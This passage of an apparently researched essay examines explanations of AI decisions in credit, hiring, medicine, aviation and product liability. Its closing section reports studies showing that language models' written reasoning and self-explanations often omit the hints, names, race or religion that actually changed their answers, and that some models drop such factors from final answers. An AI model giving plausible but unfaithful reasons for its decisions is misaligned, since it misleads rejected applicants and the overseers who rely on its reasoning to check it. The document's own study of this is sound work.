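An auditor who can run the model on any case can check whether the explanations fit it. Bordt and colleagues think it would be better for her to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates on her own data. This is good advice if she is looking for discrimination, but applicants still need explanations of why the lender refused them. The auditor can help by testing the specific claims in a sample of letters. If she also has the source code and training data, she can confirm that the lender implemented its explanation method properly and chose sensible settings, but she still can't identify one correct explanation.

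Such an audit takes a lot of skilled work. An auditor who depends on the lender for future business also has an interest in the outcome, so Goethals and colleagues want auditors with no stake in the result. Trade secrecy need not prevent an audit, since European courts and data protection authorities can already examine disputed material in confidence.

Lenders retrain their models, so a lender should keep a copy of the version that made each decision and the data it used. Otherwise, an auditor might test a letter against a different model. The lender should also keep every explanation it generated for the applicant, including those it didn't send, so that an auditor can see whether it tried several and picked one. In CK's dispute over her phone contract, a complete record of the assessment could have settled which of the two conflicting results the phone company had used. Because a lender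 could alter its own records, it should deposit copies with someone who would notice later changes.

Penalties discourage the lender from inventing a reason but not from selecting a convenient one, because the explanations that Goethals and colleagues worry about are technically correct. In the United States, the hypothetical lender could put credit history first without penalty by using a comparison that the CFPB's commentary allows. Even a false reason will go unpunished unless someone can check it against the model, so penalties depend on audits and records.

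Even with these safeguards, many explanations fit the same decision. Bordt and colleagues conclude that leaving the decision-maker no discretion would mean forbidding black-box models and requiring interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

A less drastic remedy is to ask questions that have only one answer. One such question is whether the applicant would have got the loan if her debt payments had been below 40% of her income and everything else had been the same. The answer doesn't depend on a reference group or on how the lender measures closeness. The lender can still choose among dozens of true counterfactuals if it picks the question, but it loses that choice if the applicant can put a limited number of her own questions to the model, as Freiesleben and colleagues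 propose. She would still need an auditor to confirm that the answers came from the model the lender used to refuse her.

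## Explanations as evidence that a system is safe

Hospitals have less reason than lenders to give misleading explanations of a model's output. But even an honest and accurate explanation of the output for one patient may reveal very little about the output for the next, and safety depends on the outputs for all patients.

Engineers usually argue that a system is safe by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a model advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator. The engineers might start from the claim that it will not put adults in one intensive care unit at unacceptable risk. They break this down into narrower claims, about the sensors, the model's errors or the staff's training, until they can support each one with evidence. The case doesn't cover children, and may no longer cover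 adults if the hospital replaces its monitors.

Learned models are hard to fit into a safety case. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, point out that there is no clear specification to check such models against. For example, nobody can write down exactly when a patient is ready to breathe unaided, which is one reason to have a model learn it from records. Jia and colleagues use a ventilator model to show where explanations could support a safety case, and conclude that explanations are valuable but can't establish safety by themselves.

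Before anyone uses the system, explanations might expose a fault in the model. During use, they might help a doctor notice bad advice, and after an accident they might help investigators find the cause.

In England, NHS standards require a safety case and a log of hazards for health software. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding the output of explanation methods to both. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether this would make patients safer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, treats explanations as one kind of evidence alongside others such as human review and monitoring during use. For example, the developers of SMIRK, an automotive system, combined a safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data.

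### Finding shortcuts before use

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Ordinary testing can miss it if the test data contain the same pattern. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a shortcut in a model that recognised horses in photographs. Saliency maps highlighted a corner where many of the horse photographs carried a source tag. The model stopped recognising the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it identified a horse in a picture of a car when they pasted the tag there.

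They also grouped the heat maps of many images by similarity, so that a person could look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps. This helps because a reviewer who examines only a handful of images may miss an unusual one.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, taking many of the positive and negative images from different sources. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images. A second method, which altered images to make the networks more or less likely to classify them as COVID-19, also changed the markers. The networks had partly learned to recognise where an X-ray came from.

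Here, testing on other hospitals' X-rays was enough to show that something was wrong. The explanations helped identify the cause, which a developer needs to know to fix the data. In both studies, the researchers also had something visible to find and could confirm their suspicion by editing images.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the person checking a model doesn't know what shortcut to look for. They added artificial signals to training images, such as a tag, a stripe or a background blur, so that they knew which models relied on a shortcut. They then tested feature attributions, explanations in terms of human concepts, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an output. None detected unknown shortcuts reliably, and blur was especially hard to detect.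 The attributions also raised false alarms, suggesting that normal models relied on a signal they didn't use.

A model's reliance on blur is hard to detect from a heat map, because the map shows which parts of an image influence the model's output but not which features of those parts matter. If a model relies on how blurred a bone is, the map may highlight the bone, just as a radiologist would hope.

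These findings are compatible. Explanations have exposed serious shortcuts, so developers should use them to look for faults. A safety case can cite a shortcut that the developers found and removed, along with the tests that confirmed its removal. A report that someone inspected the explanations and saw nothing unusual should carry very little weight in a safety case, even if the explanations passed every test of fidelity.

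### How many trials it takes

Suppose the safety case claims that the ventilator model gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Let p be the chance of dangerous advice in any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with p = 1/10,000 would therefore get through n trials without failing with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs so many trials that this would happen at most 5% of the time:

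0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100 takes only 299 trials, but a rate below one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,400 trials in total to support the original claim.

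Explaining outputs doesn't reduce these numbers. Suppose the developers examine 100 outputs, find them all safe, and produce a convincing explanation for each. They still have only 100 trials without a failure, which support a failure rate below about 3 in 100. To claim a lower rate, they would need reason to believe that the model handles other cases the same way. A local explanation doesn't provide this, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution may not even reveal how the model responds to small changes in the same case.

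Knowing the whole model can reduce the number of trials needed. The made-up lender's formula distinguishes only four kinds of applicant, so four trials cover every decision it can make. Trials can't cover every possible input to a model that uses continuous measurements from a ventilator, although engineers can sometimes prove that a simple model's output stays within safe limits.

The calculation also holds only if the model stays the same and future patients resemble those the tester sampled at random. Suppose the model is perfectly safe except for patients with a rare lung disease, for whom it gives dangerous advice in 0.9% of cases. If these patients make up 1% of those in the trials, the overall failure rate is 0.009%, just inside the limit. If the hospital becomes a referral centre and they rise to 20% of its patients, the rate becomes 0.18%, or 18 in 10,000. The original trials would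 include only about 300 patients with the disease, too few to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for that group.

Trials can also lack independence. Ten readings from each of 3,000 patients provide less evidence than readings from 30,000 patients, because if the model misreads a patient's lungs once, it will probably do so again. The tester must also be able to recognise a dangerous failure. And the developers can't keep retraining the model until one version passes. If they tested 20 versions separately, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

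Explanations can help check these assumptions. If a heat map suggests that the model relies on a hospital's text markers, the tester has good reason to doubt that the results will hold at another hospital and to run separate trials there.

### Helping clinicians catch errors

Few medical models could pass such a test on their own, because most are wrong far more often than once in 10,000 cases. Their safety depends partly on clinicians ignoring bad advice. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1 case in 100, and clinicians follow it in only 1 in 100 of those cases, dangerous treatment occurs once in 10,000 cases. If they follow it in 1 in 5, the rate rises to once in 500. The safety case therefore needs evidence about what clinicians do when this particular system is wrong.

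Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured something close to this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The participants assessed the first two patients without help and later ones with a model's predictions. Half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps on the patients' X-rays.

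Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One strongly favoured pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. In principle, people could have noticed the bias from the heat maps, which highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
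| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. They may have helped a little or not at all, but they clearly didn't restore clinicians to the accuracy they had without any model. The study used written cases and one type of explanation, so clinicians might do better with real patients or more informative explanations, but a hospital that wants to rely on such an improvement would have to demonstrate it.

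*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation for AI advice among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One type highlighted part of the patient's image, and the other showed a similar image from an earlier case. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with the earlier case. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Compared with showing an earlier case, highlighting made correct advice more useful but didn't make wrong advice easier to reject. The experiment had no group without explanations, so we don't know whether either type was better than no explanation.

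A hospital also can't establish whether explanations help doctors just by asking them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for simulated patients with sepsis. The model's recommendations strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation didn't increase the influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions.

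### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law nevertheless relies on clinicians to check some software. Under a 2016 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate software that supports a clinician's decisions as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets this criterion. The law firm Cooley describes the 2026 changes as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and the statutory test has not changed.

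Software that fails the test can still be lawful, but the FDA regulates it as a device. A good explanation can therefore help exempt a product from this regulation, but not if the product analyses medical images or continuous signals, which another criterion excludes. For example, a company can't avoid regulation by adding heat maps to a model that reads X-rays, and a ventilator model that analyses a stream of readings would also be a device.

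The FDA doesn't require a post-hoc explanation. It recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developers built and validated it, and which patients the data came from. It also recommends that the software give relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA also warns against overwhelming clinicians with information.

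One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and reported its overall performance, and clinicians have time to consider its suggestions. It still fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell exactly which information it uses, whether the validation data were independent and representative, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. An attribution could supply only the last of these. The guidance mentions usability testing but gives no test of whether the variables shown to the clinician actually influenced the output.

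Software for urgent decisions always fails the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA also expects more automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions, when people must act quickly. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device, however good its explanations are. This seems right, but Jabbour's results suggest that having time to look at an explanation isn't enough. The European AI Act's postponed rules on human oversight face the same difficulty.

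### Explanations in aviation

In its guidelines on AI trustworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and other users need during operations. EASA wants users to get clear explanations with the right amount of detail at the right time, and it wants the developer to establish that these explanations are valid. It also wants the system to record the data investigators need to reconstruct what happened.

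The same explanation is unlikely to suit both a pilot and an engineer. A pilot with seconds to react may need only a warning that the system is uncertain or outside the conditions its developers designed it for, while an engineer can spend a week finding out why.

EASA wants explanations, but developers must also control how they collect data and train the model, and test it within defined operating conditions. EASA expects that people won't always be able to understand a model well enough, and asks for other safeguards against the remaining risk, which could include a simpler system that takes over when the model behaves unexpectedly.

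These guidelines are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people and those that work with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

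### Finding out what went wrong

Suppose the ventilator model advises removing a patient's breathing tube, the doctor agrees, and the patient suffers brain damage. An investigator needs to know whether a sensor gave a false reading, the model gave bad advice on correct data, or the doctor overlooked a warning. An attribution might show that the oxygen reading strongly influenced the advice, but the investigator can learn more by correcting the reading and running the model again. If the advice changes, the false reading caused the original advice. The investigator can run this test only if the hospital has kept the model version and the data, as a lender should.

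The patient may also want compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability explicitly covers software, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if they weren't at fault. The patient has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps her in several steps:

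1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.
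3. If it does disclose the evidence but technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Union adds in a recital that the claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. As in the *Danfoss* case on equal pay, the party that controls a system bears more of the burden of proof if the system is opaque. If the manufacturer offers a post-hoc explanation as a rebuttal, a court should give it little weight unless an independent expert can test it on the model.

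Records may matter more than explanations here. Another recital says that courts should presume a product is defective if it lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. The AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own logging requirement, so for now this presumption will depend on logging requirements in other laws.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Research on shortcuts weakens this defence. A manufacturer that never looked at a heat map would struggle to argue that its system's reliance on a text marker in the corner of an X-ray was undiscoverable. The defence might be stronger if the system relied on blur, which may be harder to detect.

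Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, examine how explanations affect the division of blame between doctors and manufacturers by comparing an "Oracle", which gives no explanation, with an "AI Colleague", which does. They argue that explanations help establish who is responsible, and could discourage defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a manufacturer could also use an explanation to blame the doctor, by arguing that it gave her the chance to notice the error. In Jabbour's study, explanations didn't reliably give clinicians that chance. Under the new directive, the manufacturer's liability to the patient doesn't fall just because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury.

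The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old directive covered those from before that date, so neither covered products launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. By June, only Hungary had adopted a national law implementing the directive, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

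It covers only death and injury, including recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A refused loan is a financial loss, so the made-up lender's applicant couldn't use it. A separate directive on AI liability would have helped people bring fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

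The three regimes ask for explanations at different times and attach different consequences to them.

| | FDA guidance | EASA guidelines | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs to understand | The clinician | Engineers, certifiers, users and investigators | The court and the injured person |
| When | Before acting on a recommendation | During development, in use and after an accident | After an injury |
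| What they need | The basis of the recommendation | Information suited to each person's task | Relevant evidence, in understandable form if the court orders it |
| If they don't get it | The FDA regulates the software as a device | The developer has not met the guidelines, which are not yet binding | The court may presume a defect |

### Whether doctors need explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* that current post-hoc explanation methods can't reassure anyone about an individual decision. A heat map may highlight the right part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what the model detected there, and she is likely to assume it was what she would have looked for. They recommend relying instead on thorough validation on data from different places, and see explanations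 mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make the related objection that a doctor who reads a surrogate may feel that she understands the original model when she doesn't. They want regulators to focus on evidence that a system is safe and effective, including clinical trials where appropriate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues for putting accuracy before explainability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, which they use to treat bipolar disorder. They were right to use these drugs because patients got better. Insisting on a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would be hard to justify to patients if it led to more deaths. *The Human Body is a Black Box*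 (2019), a paper on a system for detecting sepsis, also questions whether clinicians have the technical expertise to use a model's explanations to interrogate and improve it.

The comparison with drugs is limited because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping. Accuracy on old records can also be misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The model would have passed a test on more records from the same hospitals, but a doctor who could read the rule would have seen the danger.

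London can accept this example, since he wants regulators to limit models to the specific tasks they have been validated for, and predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. But someone has to notice that the tasks differ, and here being able to read what the model had learned helped. The example supports interpretable models more than post-hoc explanations, which might have missed the rule or given it little prominence.

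Others reply that doctors need reasons because they have to combine a model's advice with everything else they know. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a system helps patients only if doctors interpret its output well, so a more accurate model could do more harm than a slightly less accurate one that doctors understand better. They add that doctors may refuse to use a system they can't understand, in which case patients don't benefit from its accuracy.

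Clinicians seem to want explanations. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), a pilot study with ten clinical stakeholders, treats an explanation as something that should help them decide how far to trust a model. Ten people are too few to show what clinicians in general need, and Nagendran's results are a reason not to assume that what doctors like helps them.

Ghassemi and colleagues make the stronger case about using heat maps to reassure doctors. Their opponents are right that a doctor can't tell from a model's overall accuracy when to overrule it. If the ventilator model advises waiting because a patient is breathing fast, the doctor may know that he is just frightened. To decide whether to ignore the advice, she needs to know that the model used his breathing rate and had no information about his fear. She could learn most of that from a list of the model's inputs. She could then ask someone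 with access to the model to run it with a normal breathing rate and tell her what it advises.

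## Explanations written by the language model that made the decision

A large language model can write reasons for its own output. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations screen CVs with general-purpose language models they haven't adapted to the task. An employer gives the model a job description and a CV, asks whether to interview the candidate, and gets a "no" with a paragraph of reasons that reads as if a recruiter had written it.

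The model produces the "no" and the explanation that follows, such as "because the candidate lacks management experience", in the same way. It takes all the text so far, calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. No step in this process looks up which parts of the CV led to the "no", so the explanation may be accurate, but it is not a record of the calculation that produced the decision.

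*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers such explanations unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also warns that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, so an employer should test its system with the same instructions it uses on real candidates. Many researchers are less cautious. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use a model's written reasoning treat it as a way of making the model interpretable.

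### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It can influence the answer because the model uses its earlier text as input when it generates more, whereas an explanation that an employer requests afterwards can't have had any influence. Developers adopted chain of thought because it makes models better at hard problems, and they now train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before a separate, shorter answer.

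Even reasoning that affects the answer may explain it poorly. The model still has the CV in its input when it answers, so the candidate's name can influence a rejection without appearing in the reasoning.

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, without being faithful. Suppose the rejected candidate has no management experience, and the model gives this as its reason. The reason is plausible and matches her CV, but if the model would also have rejected her with ten years of management experience, it isn't why she was rejected. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, checks whether a model's stated reasons are consistent with the CV, and acknowledges that this doesn't show whether they reflect the model's computation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluent writing can make an unfounded reason for a credit decision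 more persuasive than the correct one.

### Changing one factor

The usual test of fidelity needs no access to the model's parameters:

1. Run the model on a case and record its answer and reasons.
2. Change one factor, such as the candidate's name, and run it again.
3. If the answer is the same, set the case aside, because the factor made no visible difference.
4. If the answer has changed, check whether the reasons mention the factor.

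fidelity rate = changed answers whose reasons mention the factor / all changed answers

Suppose an employer swaps the names on 1,000 CVs and 80 decisions change. If the model's reasons mention the name in 8 of those 80 cases, the rate is 10%. This rate doesn't cover factors other than the name. A language model can also give different answers to the same text, so the employer should rerun some unchanged CVs to estimate how many decisions would have changed anyway.

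Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues to the models' instructions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates don't describe current systems.

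Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, including some released around the start of 2026. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the answer suggested by the hint, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, with no clear relation to their size. It also depended on the hint, at 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key but only 35.5% for those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

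DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new definition of acknowledgement was broader. Classifying the same 10,276 responses differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Lenders therefore have to measure a model's fidelity on their own applications, with their own instructions, rather than look it up in a published table.

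Applicants usually see only the final answer, which may leave out more than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer would leave out much of a long trace anyway.

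### Hiring and loan decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on job applications, which are very different from exam questions with hints. The researchers gave the models real CVs from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every version of the instructions prohibited discrimination.

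With simple instructions, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same CVs. Asking for written reasoning before the answer removed this gap, but a gap reappeared when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, differences reached about 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

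Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, changed its decision when the name changed. None of the reasoning cited a demographic factor. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would supply.

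In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such factors. One language model proposes factors that might matter, and the software makes pairs of applications that differ in one of them. The software reports a factor if changing it has a statistically significant effect on decisions and the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs with different outcomes. The team tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The unmentioned effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates.

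In one of their loan examples, two applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first case and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. A rejected applicant could check the ratio, find it correct, and never learn that the model had accepted the same ratio from someone else. Over 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions, and it cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions.

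Some of these effects are uncertain. A third had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and a language model wrote the altered applications, so it may sometimes have changed more than the intended factor. Not every model left out demographic factors. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the test counts a factor as mentioned even if the model dismisses it, and in loan decisions Grok often described demographic details as irrelevant. A model could therefore pass this test by writing that race is irrelevant while race still affects its decisions.

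### When written reasoning is informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones. Any short text must leave out most of what a large network calculates, so omitting a hint doesn't make the rest untrue. They sampled reasoning repeatedly from three small models. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With two less conversational hints, more attempts made little difference. They also found that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer. This could have happened with the debt-to-income ratio in the loan example.

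Written reasoning is much more informative when a model can't do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025. It gave models mathematical problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly both hid the main steps and failed to mention the clue. Another model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer could nearly always detect whether the first model had used a clue. However, METR had to write rather unnatural instructions to make the models use the clues reliably.

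In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two reasoning models. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it wrote. On questions that mostly required recall, the classifier could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before a reader could have told it from the text, while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity moved towards the answer together, though GPT-OSS-120B still showed some gap between the two.

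Rejecting a CV is probably more like answering the recall questions. As Karvonen and Marks suggest, a model can reach a decision without working through any steps and then give reasons that would suit almost any outcome. An insurance claim that requires the model to apply several policy terms to dates and amounts may be more like METR's harder clues. If so, the written steps are worth reading, because an error in one of them may well have decided the claim.

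Self-explanations also contain some real information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or income. Other models saw one of a tested model's answers and predicted what it would answer in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

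gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence for some form of self-knowledge, so the claim that self-explanations are mere invention is too strong.

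These explanations are still unreliable in individual cases. Between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that every predicting model got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. An average gain is useful to someone studying the model, but an applicant gets one explanation and can't tell whether it is among the misleading ones.

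### The factors considered and the procedure applied

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reads the American rule about factors "actually scored" as requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model. On this reading, a lender that relies on a language model's explanation of its own decision also needs evidence that the factors it lists affected the decision. Banks have no supervisory guidance on how to get this evidence, since SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

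Zaman and Srivastava's distinction is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't help such a lender much. The official commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, so an incomplete explanation can be as unlawful as a false one. The applicant also receives only one letter, so it doesn't help the lender that one attempt in 16 might have mentioned the missing factor.

A European lender has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". It could argue that the model's chain of thought is part of that procedure, since the model wrote it before answering. It couldn't argue this for a self-explanation written afterwards. But the chain of thought is only one step, and describing it would leave out whatever else influenced the answer. The lender could also describe the instructions and data it gave the model, which would be accurate but wouldn't explain how they led to a refusal.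 No court has yet ruled on either chain of thought or self-explanations.

The Court of Justice suggested telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result. This suits a language model better, because the lender can test the claim. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the changes a model proposes to reverse its answer actually do so. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could not reliably find the smallest such change. A lender could still use the model to suggest changes and keep only those that work.

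### Using the text as a draft

A language model can search a long file quickly and write clearly about what it finds, so its text may be a good first draft of a letter to an applicant. One way to limit the risk is to let a different model make the decision. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that in credit, language models are better at putting auditable attributions into words than at working out the reasons themselves. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from another model's SHAP values. The letter correctly gives the requested 48-month term as the factor that counted most against the applicant, and compares it with about 18 months among approved applicants. A reviewer can check every number in such a letter, but the explanation is only as reliable as the SHAP values.

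Checking an explanation is harder if the language model that wrote it also made the decision. Suppose the made-up lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads the applicant's file, refuses her, and drafts a letter giving her debt payments as the reason. An officer opens the file and confirms that the payments are 45% of the applicant's income, but this doesn't show whether they led to the refusal.

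To check that, she has to change the debt figure to below 40%, leave everything else the same and run the model again, preferably several times. If the result is still a refusal, she should look for what else mattered, starting with the short credit history. She needs the lender's written criteria to judge whether the reasons are acceptable. She also needs the same version of the model, the exact instructions and the full reasoning trace, because the final answer may omit something in the trace.

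Even this check of one file would probably miss discrimination. Suppose the lender runs 100 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Ten pairs get different decisions, seven favouring the woman and three the man, a difference of 4 percentage points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. With 1,000 pairs and a split of 70 to 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The lender therefore has to run matched tests on many files, separately from the check of a single file, and repeat them whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

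The officer could instead make the decision herself, using the draft only to find information in the file. Her letter would then give her own reasons, and she could answer questions about them. She would need time to read the file and the authority to disagree with the model, and it would probably help to form a view before reading the draft. If she almost never departs from the model's recommendation, a European court might well treat that recommendation as the decision, as in *SCHUFA*, and the lender would again have to explain the model.

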